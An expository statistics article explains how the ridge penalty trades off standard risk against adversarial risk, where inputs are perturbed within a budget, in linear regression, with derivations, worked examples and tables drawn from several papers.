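# The trade-off between standard and adversarial risk in ridge regression

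## What are ridge regression, standard risk and adversarial risk?

Ridge regression fits a linear model to data by choosing coefficients that match the training examples and are also small. A number λ, called the penalty, sets how much keeping the coefficients small matters compared with matching the examples. Statisticians use ridge regression mostly when a model has many features for the number of training examples, because the ordinary least squares solution is then unstable or not unique.

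The standard risk of a fitted model is its average squared error on new, unaltered inputs. Its adversarial risk is the average squared error when an adversary can shift each new input slightly, in whichever direction increases the error most. Interest in adversarial risk comes largely from neural networks, which can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Linear regression is simple enough that the adversary's best shift has an exact formula.

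The penalty can lower one risk while raising the other. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that for a certain class of problems this conflict remains at every value of λ. As the sample grows, either adversarial risk increases without limit or standard risk falls to zero more slowly than it would with no penalty. The precise statement of this result depends on the model, the estimator and the definition of adversarial risk.

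### The model and the estimator

Each training example pairs an input x, which is a list of p feature values, with a label y. The linear model is

y = xᵀθ + noise,

where xᵀθ multiplies each feature by its coefficient and adds up the results. The vector θ holds the true coefficients, which the statistician does not know, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². The true value at x is xᵀθ, the label without its noise. With n training examples, let X be the n × p matrix that has the inputs as its rows, and from here on let y also stand for the list of n training labels.

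Ridge regression picks the coefficient vector b that minimises

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. Setting the derivative to zero gives (XᵀX + nλI)b = Xᵀy, so the estimate is

θ̂ = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

This is the form in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). Hao and Zhang write the estimator as

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y.

For λ > 0 the two forms are equal. The matrix XᵀXXᵀ + nλXᵀ factors both as (XᵀX + nλI)Xᵀ and as Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI), and multiplying by the two inverses turns one form into the other. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026), a paper on tree ensembles, includes the same check. Hao and Zhang's form is more convenient when features outnumber examples, because it requires inverting an n × n matrix instead of a p × p one. It also shows that θ̂ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Some papers leave out the factor n, so their penalties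 are n times as large for the same fit.

The ridge objective has a unique minimiser for any n and p when λ > 0, as *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) sets out. When λ = 0 and there are more features than examples, many coefficient vectors fit the training data equally well. The ridgeless estimator is the limit of θ̂ as λ goes to 0, and *Double Descent* (2024) explains that this limit is the shortest least-squares solution. Each eigenvector of XᵀX/n is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue s measures how much the training inputs spread along it. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficient in that direction by s/(s + λ). At λ = 0.1, a direction with s = 10 keeps 99% of its coefficient and a direction with s = 0.01 keeps 9%. As λ goes to 0, the factor tends to 1 wherever s is positive, while the coefficient stays at zero in directions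 where the training inputs have no spread, which makes the limit the shortest solution.

If X has rank n, this shortest solution fits every training label exactly, including its noise. It may still predict well on new inputs, which researchers call benign overfitting.

### Variances and limits

Suppose the features have mean zero. Their covariance matrix Σ = E[xxᵀ] has eigenvectors, the principal directions of the data, and eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ ..., which are the variances of the data along those directions. (The eigenvalues carry subscripts; the penalty λ does not.) If a fit misses the true coefficients by v = θ̂ − θ, its average squared prediction error is

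vᵀΣv = λ₁v₁² + λ₂v₂² + ...,

where vᵢ is the miss along direction i. A miss in a direction of tiny variance therefore costs almost nothing on ordinary inputs, since ordinary inputs hardly move that way. The adversary has no such restriction, and a large coefficient in a low-variance direction is as useful to it as one anywhere else.

Hao and Zhang's theorems describe what happens as n grows. They let Σ change with n, so they apply to a sequence of problems, each with more data and usually more features than the one before. A quantity converges to 0 if it eventually stays below any positive threshold, however small, and it diverges if it eventually stays above any level, however high. One quantity is of larger order than another if the ratio of the first to the second diverges. Both can still converge to 0, as 1/√n and 1/n do. At n = 10,000, these equal 0.01 and 0.0001. Standard risk can vanish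 "more slowly" in this sense. Constant factors don't affect these statements, so bounds that are off by a factor of 2 are good enough.

### The two risks

For a fresh input x, Hao and Zhang define the standard risk of θ̂ as

standard risk = E[(xᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ)²].

Standard risk is the mean squared error of the prediction against the true value, not against a new noisy label. This equals the mean squared error against new labels minus σ², the part that no predictor could avoid. A perfect estimate therefore has standard risk 0.

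The average is over the new input, the noise in the training labels and the signs of the true coefficients. Hao and Zhang make each coordinate of θ positive or negative independently and with equal probability, so products of different coordinates average to zero and only the squares remain. They do not average over the training inputs X, so the risk still depends on which inputs were drawn. The theorems therefore hold "in probability", meaning that the chance of drawing inputs for which the risk departs from the stated behavior goes to 0 as n grows.

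Adversarial risk has the same averages with a maximum inside them:

adversarial risk = E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ α of ((x + δ)ᵀθ̂ − xᵀθ)²].

The adversary picks the shift δ after seeing x, and the attack budget α limits the Euclidean length of δ. When α = 0, adversarial risk reduces to standard risk. The shift changes only the model's input, so the target is still xᵀθ, the true value at the clean input.

Whether a budget is small depends on the length of the inputs. In *Robust Linear Regression*, Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) call attacks "genuinely small" only if they are of smaller order than the average length of x. With p independent features of variance 1, that length is about √p, so even a budget well above 1 can be small when p is large.

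### The adversary's best shift

For a single input, write e = xᵀ(θ̂ − θ) for the model's error before any attack. A shift δ changes the prediction by δᵀθ̂, so the error becomes e + δᵀθ̂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality δᵀθ̂ lies between −α‖θ̂‖ and α‖θ̂‖, and the adversary reaches either end by spending its whole budget along θ̂ or directly against it. It pushes whichever way the model already errs. The largest squared error is

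(|e| + α‖θ̂‖)² = e² + 2α‖θ̂‖|e| + α²‖θ̂‖².

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove the corresponding formula for other ways of measuring the shift, each with a matching way of measuring the length of θ̂. For Euclidean attacks, the formula depends on the fitted model only through its clean error and its coefficient norm ‖θ̂‖, which is the most the prediction can move per unit of shift.

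The middle term is awkward to average, but it is easy to trap. It is never negative, so dropping it gives a lower bound. And 2ab ≤ a² + b² for any two numbers, so it is at most e² + α²‖θ̂‖², which gives an upper bound. Taking averages,

α²E‖θ̂‖² + standard risk ≤ adversarial risk ≤ 2(α²E‖θ̂‖² + standard risk).

Hao and Zhang's analysis relies on this pair of inequalities. If standard risk goes to 0 while α is fixed, adversarial risk diverges exactly when the average squared coefficient norm does, so they can study the effect of attacks through the length of the coefficient vector. The quantity the inequalities bound also resembles what ridge regression minimises, an error plus a multiple of squared length. Hao and Zhang take that as a reason to study ridge estimators when adversarial risk is the main concern.

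If the inputs are Gaussian there is no need for bounds. The average of |e| is then √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times its root mean square, and for a fixed coefficient vector Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, give

adversarial risk = standard risk + 2√(2/π) · α‖θ̂‖ · √(standard risk) + α²‖θ̂‖².

### An example with two features

Let the inputs be Gaussian with two uncorrelated features, of variance 1 and 0.01. Let the true coefficients be θ = (1, 0), so the low-variance feature is irrelevant, and let α = 0.5. This makes the attack large, about half the length of a typical input, but keeps the arithmetic simple.

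Suppose noise in the training labels has led to the fit θ̂ = (0.9, 2). The coefficient on the irrelevant feature is 2 instead of 0, but the standard risk is only 1 × 0.1² + 0.01 × 2² = 0.05. For the input x = (1, 0.1), the true value is 1 and the model predicts 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The coefficient norm is √4.81 ≈ 2.19, so the adversary can raise the prediction by 0.5 × 2.19 ≈ 1.10, to about 2.20, by shifting the input by about (0.21, 0.46). Most of this shift is in the irrelevant feature. The squared error rises from 0.01 to about 1.43.

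The table compares this fit with a more conservative one and with the true model, averaging over all inputs. The coefficient vectors were chosen by hand to illustrate the formulas, not produced by a ridge fit.

| Coefficients | Squared norm | Standard risk | Lower bound | Adversarial risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 2), noisy fit | 4.81 | 0.050 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 2.51 |
| (0.7, 0.1), cautious fit | 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
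| (1, 0), truth | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The cautious fit has nearly twice the standard risk of the noisy one and less than a quarter of its adversarial risk.

The true coefficients, in the last row, make no error on clean inputs, but their adversarial risk is α²‖θ‖² rather than zero because the adversary changes the model's input while the target stays the same. When Hao and Zhang call the true function robust, they mean that its adversarial risk divided by α² is ‖θ‖², which is finite. Their theorems therefore use this ratio, and an estimator fails badly when its ratio diverges while the true function's ratio stays finite.

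The true model θ does not always have the lowest adversarial risk. Xing and colleagues show that when all features are uncorrelated with variance 1, no linear model has lower adversarial risk than θ for budgets up to √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Between 0.80 and about 1.25, a shrunken copy of θ does better, and beyond 1.25 the best model sets every coefficient to zero. With unequal variances, the first threshold becomes √(2/π)‖θ‖/√(θᵀΣ⁻¹θ). This is again 0.80 in the two-feature example, so 0.25 is the lowest adversarial risk any linear model can achieve there. If the true coefficients were (0, 1), with all the signal in the low-variance feature, the threshold would be 0.08.

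### Three definitions in use

Papers in this field define adversarial risk in different ways, which can make compatible results look contradictory. Hao and Zhang compare the prediction at the attacked input with the true value at the clean input. Xing and colleagues use the same definition for their main results, as do Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) in *Robust Linear Regression*, which is a different paper from the similarly titled one cited above. Peng and Yang also use it in two papers on regression functions that need not be linear, *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) and *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026).

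Other papers measure the attacked prediction against the noisy label y. These include *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020), Ribeiro and Schön's paper, and Dohmatob and Scetbon's paper on attack sizes. Xing and colleagues mention this definition as a variant. Peng and Yang (2025) observed that it gives the adversary more information, since the adversary knows the label and can push in the direction the noise already points. With Gaussian inputs and noise, using the noisy label replaces standard risk with standard risk plus σ² throughout the formula.

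Donhauser, Țifrea and colleagues, in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, keep the true value as the target but restrict the adversary. The adversary's shifts must be orthogonal to θ so that they leave the true value unchanged, just as an image can be altered without changing what it depicts. Both Peng and Yang papers list this work as using the unrestricted definition, but its set of permitted shifts includes the orthogonality condition. The adversary can therefore exploit only the part of θ̂ that is orthogonal to θ, and the true coefficients have zero adversarial risk. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, also study a setting where the best linear predictor has zero standard error and zero robust error. Under Hao and Zhang's definition, both errors could be zero only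 if θ were zero.

Here are the same three coefficient vectors under each definition, with α = 0.5 as before and a noise variance of 0.25.

| Coefficients | Against the true value | Against the noisy label | Shifts orthogonal to θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 2), noisy fit | 1.64 | 2.46 | 1.41 |
| (0.7, 0.1), cautious fit | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| (1, 0), truth | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0 |

The noisy fit has the highest risk in every column, but the cautious fit and the truth swap ranks when the target is the noisy label. More generally, in Javanmard and colleagues' setting, which uses the noisy label, the coefficients that minimise adversarial risk are always a shrunken copy of θ when there is noise and the budget is positive. Under Hao and Zhang's definition, which uses the true value, θ remains the best choice up to a budget of 0.80 with the same equal-variance features. At small budgets, accuracy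 and robustness therefore conflict when risk is measured against the noisy label, but not when it is measured against the true value.

The choice of target affects one half of Hao and Zhang's theorem, the claim about how fast standard risk vanishes. If risk is measured against noisy labels with a fixed σ², the standard risks of two ridge estimators could both level off at σ², and their ratio would then tend to 1 even if one approached σ² far more slowly than the other. The choice does not affect whether adversarial risk diverges as long as σ² stays bounded, because adding a bounded amount cannot create or cancel a divergence.

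## How does each risk change as the penalty grows?

Standard risk and the average squared coefficient norm together determine adversarial risk to within a factor of two, so the effect of λ on adversarial risk can be understood from its effect on those two quantities. Each quantity has one part from the true coefficients and one from noise in the training labels, and λ affects the two parts differently.

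### Signal and noise

The training labels are y = Xθ + ε, where ε is the list of n noise values. Putting this into the ridge formula gives

θ̂ = Mθ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹ε, with M = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹X.

The first term is the fit that ridge regression would produce from noiseless labels, and the second is what the noise adds. Because the noise has mean zero, products of the two terms average to zero and only the squares remain. Hao and Zhang obtain

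standard risk = E[θᵀ(I − M)Σ(I − M)θ] + σ² tr(XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻²),

average squared norm = E[θᵀM²θ] + σ² tr(XXᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻²).

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the remaining average is over the signs of θ. In each line the first term is the signal and the second is the noise. At λ = 0 the two lines match the formulas of Ribeiro and Schön for the shortest least-squares solution, apart from the extra σ² that comes from their noisy-label target. M is then a projection that keeps the part of θ in the span of the training inputs and drops the rest.

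The traces are easier to read one direction at a time. Let s₁, s₂, ... be the positive eigenvalues of XᵀX/n, and let qⱼ be the variance of new inputs along eigenvector j. Then

noise part of standard risk = (σ²/n) Σⱼ qⱼsⱼ/(sⱼ + λ)²,

noise part of squared norm = (σ²/n) Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ)².

The sums differ only in the factor qⱼ, so noise fitted along low-variance directions counts for much more in the norm than in standard risk.

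### The norm always falls

As λ grows, the shrinkage factor s/(s + λ) gets smaller in every direction, so the coefficient norm falls on every training set, not just on average. The norm goes to 0 as λ goes to infinity.

Most of the fall comes from directions in which the training inputs vary little. In the noise part of the squared norm, a direction with s = 0.01 contributes 100σ²/n when λ = 0 and 0.83σ²/n when λ = 0.1. For a direction with s = 10, the same increase in λ lowers the contribution only from 0.1σ²/n to 0.098σ²/n. The signal part of the squared norm cannot exceed ‖θ‖², because M only shrinks θ. If the fitted coefficients are much longer than the true ones, the excess comes from noise, and a small penalty can remove most of it.

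This holds when the penalty and the norm use the same units. Statisticians often rescale the features to equal variance before applying the penalty, then convert the coefficients back to the original units. *Anomalies in the Foundations of Ridge Regression* describes a hospital staffing dataset on which the length of the converted coefficients first fell with λ, then rose, and only later fell to zero. Sensitivity to an adversary depends on the length of the coefficients in the units that limit the adversary's shift, so after rescaling, a larger penalty can increase sensitivity.

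### Standard risk usually falls and then rises

A larger penalty also lowers the noise part of standard risk, since every term of its sum shrinks. It usually raises the signal part. The matrix I − M multiplies the true coefficient along each eigenvector by λ/(s + λ), the fraction of the coefficient that the fit misses, and this fraction grows with λ.

The classical case has fewer features than examples and measures error in the coefficients. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows that bias (the signal part) starts at zero in this case and rises with λ, while variance (the noise part) falls. Near λ = 0, the squared bias grows in proportion to λ² but the variance falls in proportion to λ, so a small enough penalty always reduces this error. Hoerl and Kennard proved in 1970 that some λ > 0 always has a lower mean squared error than the unpenalised estimator, a theorem restated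 in *High heritability does not imply accurate prediction* (2020).

The theorem does not extend to models with more features than examples. The training inputs then do not vary in some directions, and the fit misses the part of θ in those directions even at λ = 0. When the features also have unequal variances, the errors in different directions interact. As λ grows from 0, the signal part of standard risk can then at first either rise in proportion to λ or fall.

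Where the lowest standard risk lies depends on how the signal lines up with the spectrum. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* collects the known cases, in which n and p grow in proportion:

- If there are fewer features than examples, the best λ is positive.
- If θ is equally likely to point in any direction, the best λ is pσ²/(n‖θ‖²), a result of Dobriban and Wager that holds for any feature covariance.
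- If there are more features than examples and the signal lies mostly in high-variance directions, the best λ can be zero or negative.

A negative λ gives a coefficient vector with a larger norm than the ridgeless one. In *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, Wu and Xu (2020) gave conditions under which a negative λ is optimal and connected this result to implicit regularisation in models with many features.

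In all these cases, the coefficients approach zero as λ grows, so the model's prediction approaches 0 for every input and standard risk approaches θᵀΣθ, the variance of the true values. Adversarial risk approaches the same value, because shifting an input does not change the prediction when the coefficients are zero.

### The order of the two optimal penalties

For a fixed training set and Gaussian test inputs, the penalty λ that minimizes adversarial risk is never smaller than the one that minimizes standard risk.

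The proof uses the exact formula for Gaussian inputs, which Scetbon and Dohmatob derive for any covariance and Javanmard and colleagues derive for features of equal variance and noisy labels. Under this formula, adversarial risk increases with both standard risk and the norm. Raising λ from any smaller value to the clean optimum lowers the norm, as any increase in λ does, and cannot raise standard risk, which is lowest there. Adversarial risk is therefore lower at the clean optimum than at any smaller penalty. The argument doesn't require standard risk to have only one local minimum, and it also holds when risk is measured against noisy labels.

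A similar comparison rules out penalties above the robust optimum. They give an estimator with a smaller norm but no lower adversarial risk, so its standard risk must be higher. Anyone who cares about both risks should therefore pick λ between the two optima. Raising λ from below the clean optimum up to it lowers both risks. Between the optima, any reduction in adversarial risk increases standard risk.

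If the clean optimum is positive, the robust optimum is strictly larger for any budget α > 0. Standard risk is flat at its minimum, so a small increase in λ from there raises it in proportion to the square of the increase, while the norm falls in direct proportion to the increase. A statistician who tunes λ on clean validation data is therefore aiming for a penalty that is too small to minimize adversarial risk.

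The two optima can differ even without label noise. Suppose all features have variance 1, the labels are exact and features outnumber examples. The ridgeless estimator then has the lowest standard risk of any λ ≥ 0, but standard risk is again flat at λ = 0, so some positive penalty has lower adversarial risk. Donhauser and colleagues found the same gap for their restricted adversary. With a budget of 0.4, the best λ for robust risk stayed well above zero and grew with the ratio of features to examples. To explain this, they split θ̂ into a part along θ and a part orthogonal to it. When features greatly outnumber examples, a larger λ shrinks the orthogonal part faster than it increases the error along θ. Robust risk puts more weight on the orthogonal error, whereas standard risk weights both errors equally.

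*Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (2023) describes a related effect in a two-stage method. The first stage fits a clean ridge model and uses it to label extra inputs, and the second trains adversarially on those inputs. In its simulations, a small λ in the first stage gave the lowest clean risk but was not the best choice for the final robust model, because the second stage changes the relative importance of bias and variance.

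The proof of the ordering compares penalties on a single training set with fixed labels. It doesn't cover Hao and Zhang's risks, which also average over label noise and the signs of θ. The average of the formula's middle term, 2√(2/π) · α‖θ̂‖ · √(standard risk), doesn't have to fall when the averages of the other two terms do. But their upper and lower bounds on adversarial risk don't include a middle term, so each bound is lowest at a penalty equal to or larger than the one that minimizes standard risk.

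### Low-variance features act as an extra penalty

A small example shows how far apart the two optima are and how much accuracy is lost by moving between them, which the ordering alone doesn't show. The example is worked out from the trace formulas and doesn't come from Hao and Zhang's paper.

Let one feature have variance 1 and a true coefficient of 1. Add p weak features with variance T/p each, so that their total variance is T, and give them true coefficients of zero. All features are Gaussian and independent, and p is much larger than n. Writing z for the list of n training values of the strong feature, we have

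XXᵀ = zzᵀ + W,

where W comes from the weak features. Each diagonal entry of W adds up p squares and is close to T. Each off-diagonal entry adds up p products with random signs, which mostly cancel. With p much larger than n, W is therefore close to T times the identity matrix, and

XXᵀ + nλI ≈ zzᵀ + (T + nλ)I = zzᵀ + nκI, where κ = λ + τ and τ = T/n.

The weak features change this matrix exactly as a ridge penalty of size τ would, so the effective penalty is the sum κ = λ + τ. Because κ equals τ even when λ = 0, a λ much smaller than τ changes the fit very little.

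The same addition appears in more general settings. Hao and Zhang's bounds contain nλ plus the total variance of the tail (the many low-variance directions of the data). *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), which studies classification, adds the regularisation parameter to the tail's total variance in its main condition on the data.

This also explains why the best λ can be negative. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) studies regressions with added features that are pure noise, and finds that these features shrink the other coefficients as a ridge penalty would. The best λ is the ideal total penalty minus the amount the noise features already supply, so it is negative when they supply more than the ideal.

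### The two risks in the example

The strong feature's coefficient is zᵀ(zzᵀ + nκI)⁻¹y. Since ‖z‖² is close to n, this is about zᵀy/(n(1 + κ)). The labels are y = z + ε, so the coefficient is about 1/(1 + κ) plus noise of variance σ²/(n(1 + κ)²). On average, it is below the true value of 1 by about κ/(1 + κ).

The squared weak coefficients add up to about T‖(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y‖². Nearly all the label noise, with squared length about nσ², is orthogonal to z, and there the inverse matrix simply divides by nκ. The sum is therefore about T · nσ²/(nκ)² = σ²τ/κ². New inputs have variance T/p along each weak feature, so these coefficients add T/p times that amount to standard risk, which is σ²(n/p)(τ/κ)². Collecting the terms,

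standard risk ≈ (κ/(1 + κ))² + σ²/(n(1 + κ)²) + σ²(n/p)(τ/κ)²,

squared norm ≈ 1/(1 + κ)² + σ²τ/κ².

The second formula omits the small amount of signal that ends up in the weak coefficients. This signal adds at most 0.01 to the squared norm in the numbers below.

This example uses n = 10,000 examples, T = 100, p = 10⁸ and σ² = 1, so τ = 0.01. The attack budget is α = 0.1, about 1% of the length of a typical input, which is about 10. The middle column of adversarial risks comes from substituting the two approximations into the Gaussian formula.

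| λ | κ | Standard risk | Squared norm | Lower bound | Adversarial risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00030 | 101 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 2.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00051 | 26.0 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 1.83 | 0.027 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

The ridgeless model predicts very well on clean inputs. Its standard risk is 0.0003, while the true values have a variance of 1, and each of the formula's three terms contributes about 0.0001. But the model's coefficient norm is about 10, so an input shift of length 0.1 can change a prediction by 1, which is one standard deviation of the true values. The same shift changes the true function by at most 0.1, so the true coefficients have an adversarial risk of 0.01.

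Raising λ to 0.01 doubles the effective penalty. The noise part of the squared norm falls to a quarter, and adversarial risk falls nearly as much, while standard risk rises by about 70%. At λ = 0.09, adversarial risk is 22 times lower than without a penalty, and standard risk is 28 times higher. Nearly all of that standard risk is signal error, because the penalty shrinks the strong coefficient from its true value of 1 to about 0.91. Raising λ to 0.99 shrinks the strong coefficient further, to 0.5, and both risks are worse than at 0.09.

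Standard risk is lowest at about λ = 0.0001 by the formulas, but these approximations are too rough to distinguish that value from zero. With more weak features and the same total variance T, the last term of standard risk would vanish and the ideal effective penalty would be σ²/n = 0.0001. The weak features already supply 0.01, so the best λ would be negative, about −0.0099. Adversarial risk is lowest near λ = 0.09 by the Gaussian formula and near 0.10 by either bound, but the best λ depends on the budget. With α = 0.01, a tenth of the budget above, the bounds are lowest near λ = 0.02, where standard risk is about 0.0011, nearly four times the ridgeless value.

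In this example, increasing the penalty raises the signal error in standard risk and lowers the noise part of the squared norm. For small κ the signal error is close to κ², and the noise part is σ²τ/κ². Their product is σ²τ/(1 + κ)², which equals 0.0098 at λ = 0 and 0.0083 at λ = 0.09, so over this range one term rises by roughly the same factor as the other falls. To bring the noise part down to 1, the effective penalty must reach √(σ²τ) = 0.1, and the signal error is then about 0.008. With much less label noise, the ridgeless norm would already be close to 1, so a larger penalty would have little noise to remove. Hao and Zhang's general theorem relies on a lower bound for a similar product, standard risk times squared norm, for spectra with many different variances.

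## How large is the trade-off when all features have equal variance?

The last example had one strong feature and a great many weak ones. When every feature has variance 1 instead, the standard and adversarial risks both have exact limits. The size of the trade-off then depends on the label noise, the attack budget and the number of features per training example. However, a model that predicts well can never be much more sensitive than the true function.

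### The best compromises with unlimited data

Some conflict between the two risks can remain even if the statistician has unlimited data and therefore knows θ. Javanmard and colleagues worked out the best compromises for Gaussian features of variance 1, measuring adversarial risk against the noisy label. A linear model is a best compromise if no other linear model improves on one risk without doing worse on the other. These models form a curve called the Pareto frontier. Both risks are convex in the coefficients, so each point on the frontier minimises

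w × standard risk + adversarial risk

for some weight w ≥ 0. (Javanmard and colleagues write λ for this weight, which has nothing to do with the ridge penalty.) They proved that the minimiser is always the true vector divided by 1 + γ, where γ solves

γ = (α² + cαA) / (1 + w + cα/A),

A = √((1 + γ)²σ² + γ²‖θ‖²) / ‖θ‖,

and c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. The quantity A is the model's root mean squared error on clean noisy labels, divided by its coefficient norm.

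Since A depends on γ, the two equations must be solved together, which can be done by repeated substitution. In Javanmard and colleagues' illustration, the noise variance and the squared signal norm are both 1, and the attack budget is 0.5. With all the weight on adversarial risk (w = 0), a first guess of γ = 1 gives 0.97, then 0.95, and the values settle at 0.93. The most robust linear model therefore has coefficients about half as large as the true ones.

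The table gives four points on this frontier. Standard risk leaves out the noise variance of 1, which no model can avoid, while adversarial risk includes it.

| Weight w on standard risk | γ | Fraction of θ kept | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all the weight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.014 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.068 | 1.81 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.233 | 1.76 |

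Shrinking the coefficients slightly from their true values lowers adversarial risk much more than it raises standard risk. Shrinking them by 12% lowers adversarial risk by 0.13 and adds only 0.014 to standard risk. The last step in the table lowers adversarial risk by 0.06 but adds 0.165 to standard risk.

This frontier exists because of the label noise. Even at the true coefficients, the model's errors on the noisy labels have standard deviation σ. The adversary makes each error larger, so shortening the coefficient vector slightly always lowers adversarial risk. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 instead of 1, γ at w = 0 falls from 0.93 to about 0.075. Measuring risk against the true value is equivalent to setting σ = 0, and the frontier is then the single point θ for budgets up to Xing and colleagues' threshold of 0.80. At α = 1, still with σ = 0, the model with the lowest adversarial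 risk has coefficients exactly half as large as the true ones.

### Ridge regression traces the frontier

With p fixed and n growing, XᵀX/n approaches the identity matrix and Xᵀy/n approaches θ. The ridge estimate therefore approaches θ/(1 + λ), which is the frontier solution with γ = λ. With unlimited data, no other linear method can achieve a better trade-off than ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty. In the illustration, penalties from 0 to 0.93 give all the best trade-offs, and larger penalties increase both risks.

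The same is true for Gaussian features with any covariance Σ. Write b for a candidate coefficient vector, r for its root mean squared error on clean noisy labels, so that r² = σ² + (b − θ)ᵀΣ(b − θ), and A = r/‖b‖ as before. The weighted objective is

(1 + w)r² + 2cα‖b‖r + α²‖b‖².

Setting half its derivative to zero gives

(1 + w)Σ(b − θ) + cα(Ab + Σ(b − θ)/A) + α²b = 0.

Collecting the terms in Σ(b − θ) and the terms in b, and dividing by the coefficient of the first, leaves

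Σ(b − θ) + γb = 0, so b = (Σ + γI)⁻¹Σθ,

with the same expression for γ in terms of w, α and A. Since the objective is convex, this solution is the minimum. Ridge regression with unlimited data approaches (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ, so it again traces the whole frontier with λ = γ. (If the budget is so large that the best model has no coefficients left, the matching penalty is infinite.)

Ridge regression is optimal whether or not the features have equal variance, but it helps much more when the variances differ. An example with two features compares the true coefficients, (1, 1), with ridge regression at λ = 0.1, using noise variance 1 and an adversarial budget of 0.5.

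| Feature variances | Ridge coefficients | Standard risk | Adversarial risk of the truth | Adversarial risk of ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (0.91, 0.91) | 0.017 | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 1 and 0.01 | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.017 | 2.63 | 1.96 |

The penalty raises standard risk by the same amount in both rows. With unequal variances, it removes nine tenths of the second coefficient, a coefficient that hardly matters for prediction but gives the adversary as much leverage as the first. With equal variances, neither coefficient is like this, and every reduction in the norm removes an equally useful part of the signal.

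### Limits when features and examples grow together

With limited data, the fit also contains errors from noise and from directions in which the training inputs do not vary. The usual way to study these errors is to let n and p grow together while p/n approaches a constant φ. The signal norm ‖θ‖ and the noise variance σ² stay fixed.

The trace formulas for ridge regression depend on the eigenvalues s of XᵀX/n. If every feature has variance 1, new inputs vary equally in all directions, and for Gaussian features no direction is special, so each eigenvector carries on average a share ‖θ‖²/p of the squared signal. Both risks then depend on only two averages over the p eigenvalues:

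m = average of 1/(s + λ), and m₂ = average of 1/(s + λ)².

A fit misses a fraction λ/(s + λ) of the true coefficient along each eigenvector and keeps the rest, s/(s + λ) = 1 − λ/(s + λ). Squaring and averaging gives ‖θ‖²λ²m₂ for the signal part of standard risk and ‖θ‖²(1 − 2λm + λ²m₂) for the signal part of the squared norm. For the noise part, s/(s + λ)² equals 1/(s + λ) − λ/(s + λ)², and its average is m − λm₂. Therefore

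standard risk → ‖θ‖²λ²m₂ + σ²φ(m − λm₂),

squared norm → ‖θ‖²(1 − 2λm + λ²m₂) + σ²φ(m − λm₂).

As n and p grow, the eigenvalues settle into a fixed pattern, the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. The average m, which mathematicians call the Stieltjes transform of this distribution (evaluated at −λ), is the positive solution of

φλm² + (1 − φ + λ)m − 1 = 0.

Raising λ lowers m at the rate m₂, so differentiating this equation gives

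m₂ = (φm² + m) / (2φλm + 1 − φ + λ).

Donhauser and colleagues prove the limit for standard risk in this form. Both quantities converge to constants, so the exact Gaussian formula for adversarial risk applies directly to their limits.

### An example with twice as many features as examples

Let φ = 2, ‖θ‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.5. At λ = 1 the middle term of the quadratic is zero, so 2m² = 1 and m = 0.707. The second formula gives m₂ = 1.707/2.828 = 0.604. Since σ²φ = 1, the noise part is 0.707 − 0.604 = 0.104. Standard risk is 0.604 + 0.104 = 0.707, and the squared norm is 1 − 1.414 + 0.604 + 0.104 = 0.293. These sums use unrounded values. The table also covers other penalties and lists the adversarial risk against the true value for a budget of 0.3.

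| λ | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| → 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.569 |
| 0.1 | 0.867 | 0.782 | 1.332 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.951 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.110 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 0.867 | 0.023 | 0.936 |
| → ∞ | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

The ridgeless estimator predicts no better on clean inputs than a model that always outputs 0, and it does much worse under attack. Raising λ to 1, the clean optimum pσ²/(n‖θ‖²), lowers standard risk by 29% and adversarial risk by 39%. Beyond λ = 1, standard risk rises, while adversarial risk keeps falling until about λ = 2.9, so the row for λ = 3 is close to the robust optimum. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 3 raises standard risk by 7% and lowers adversarial risk by 5%.

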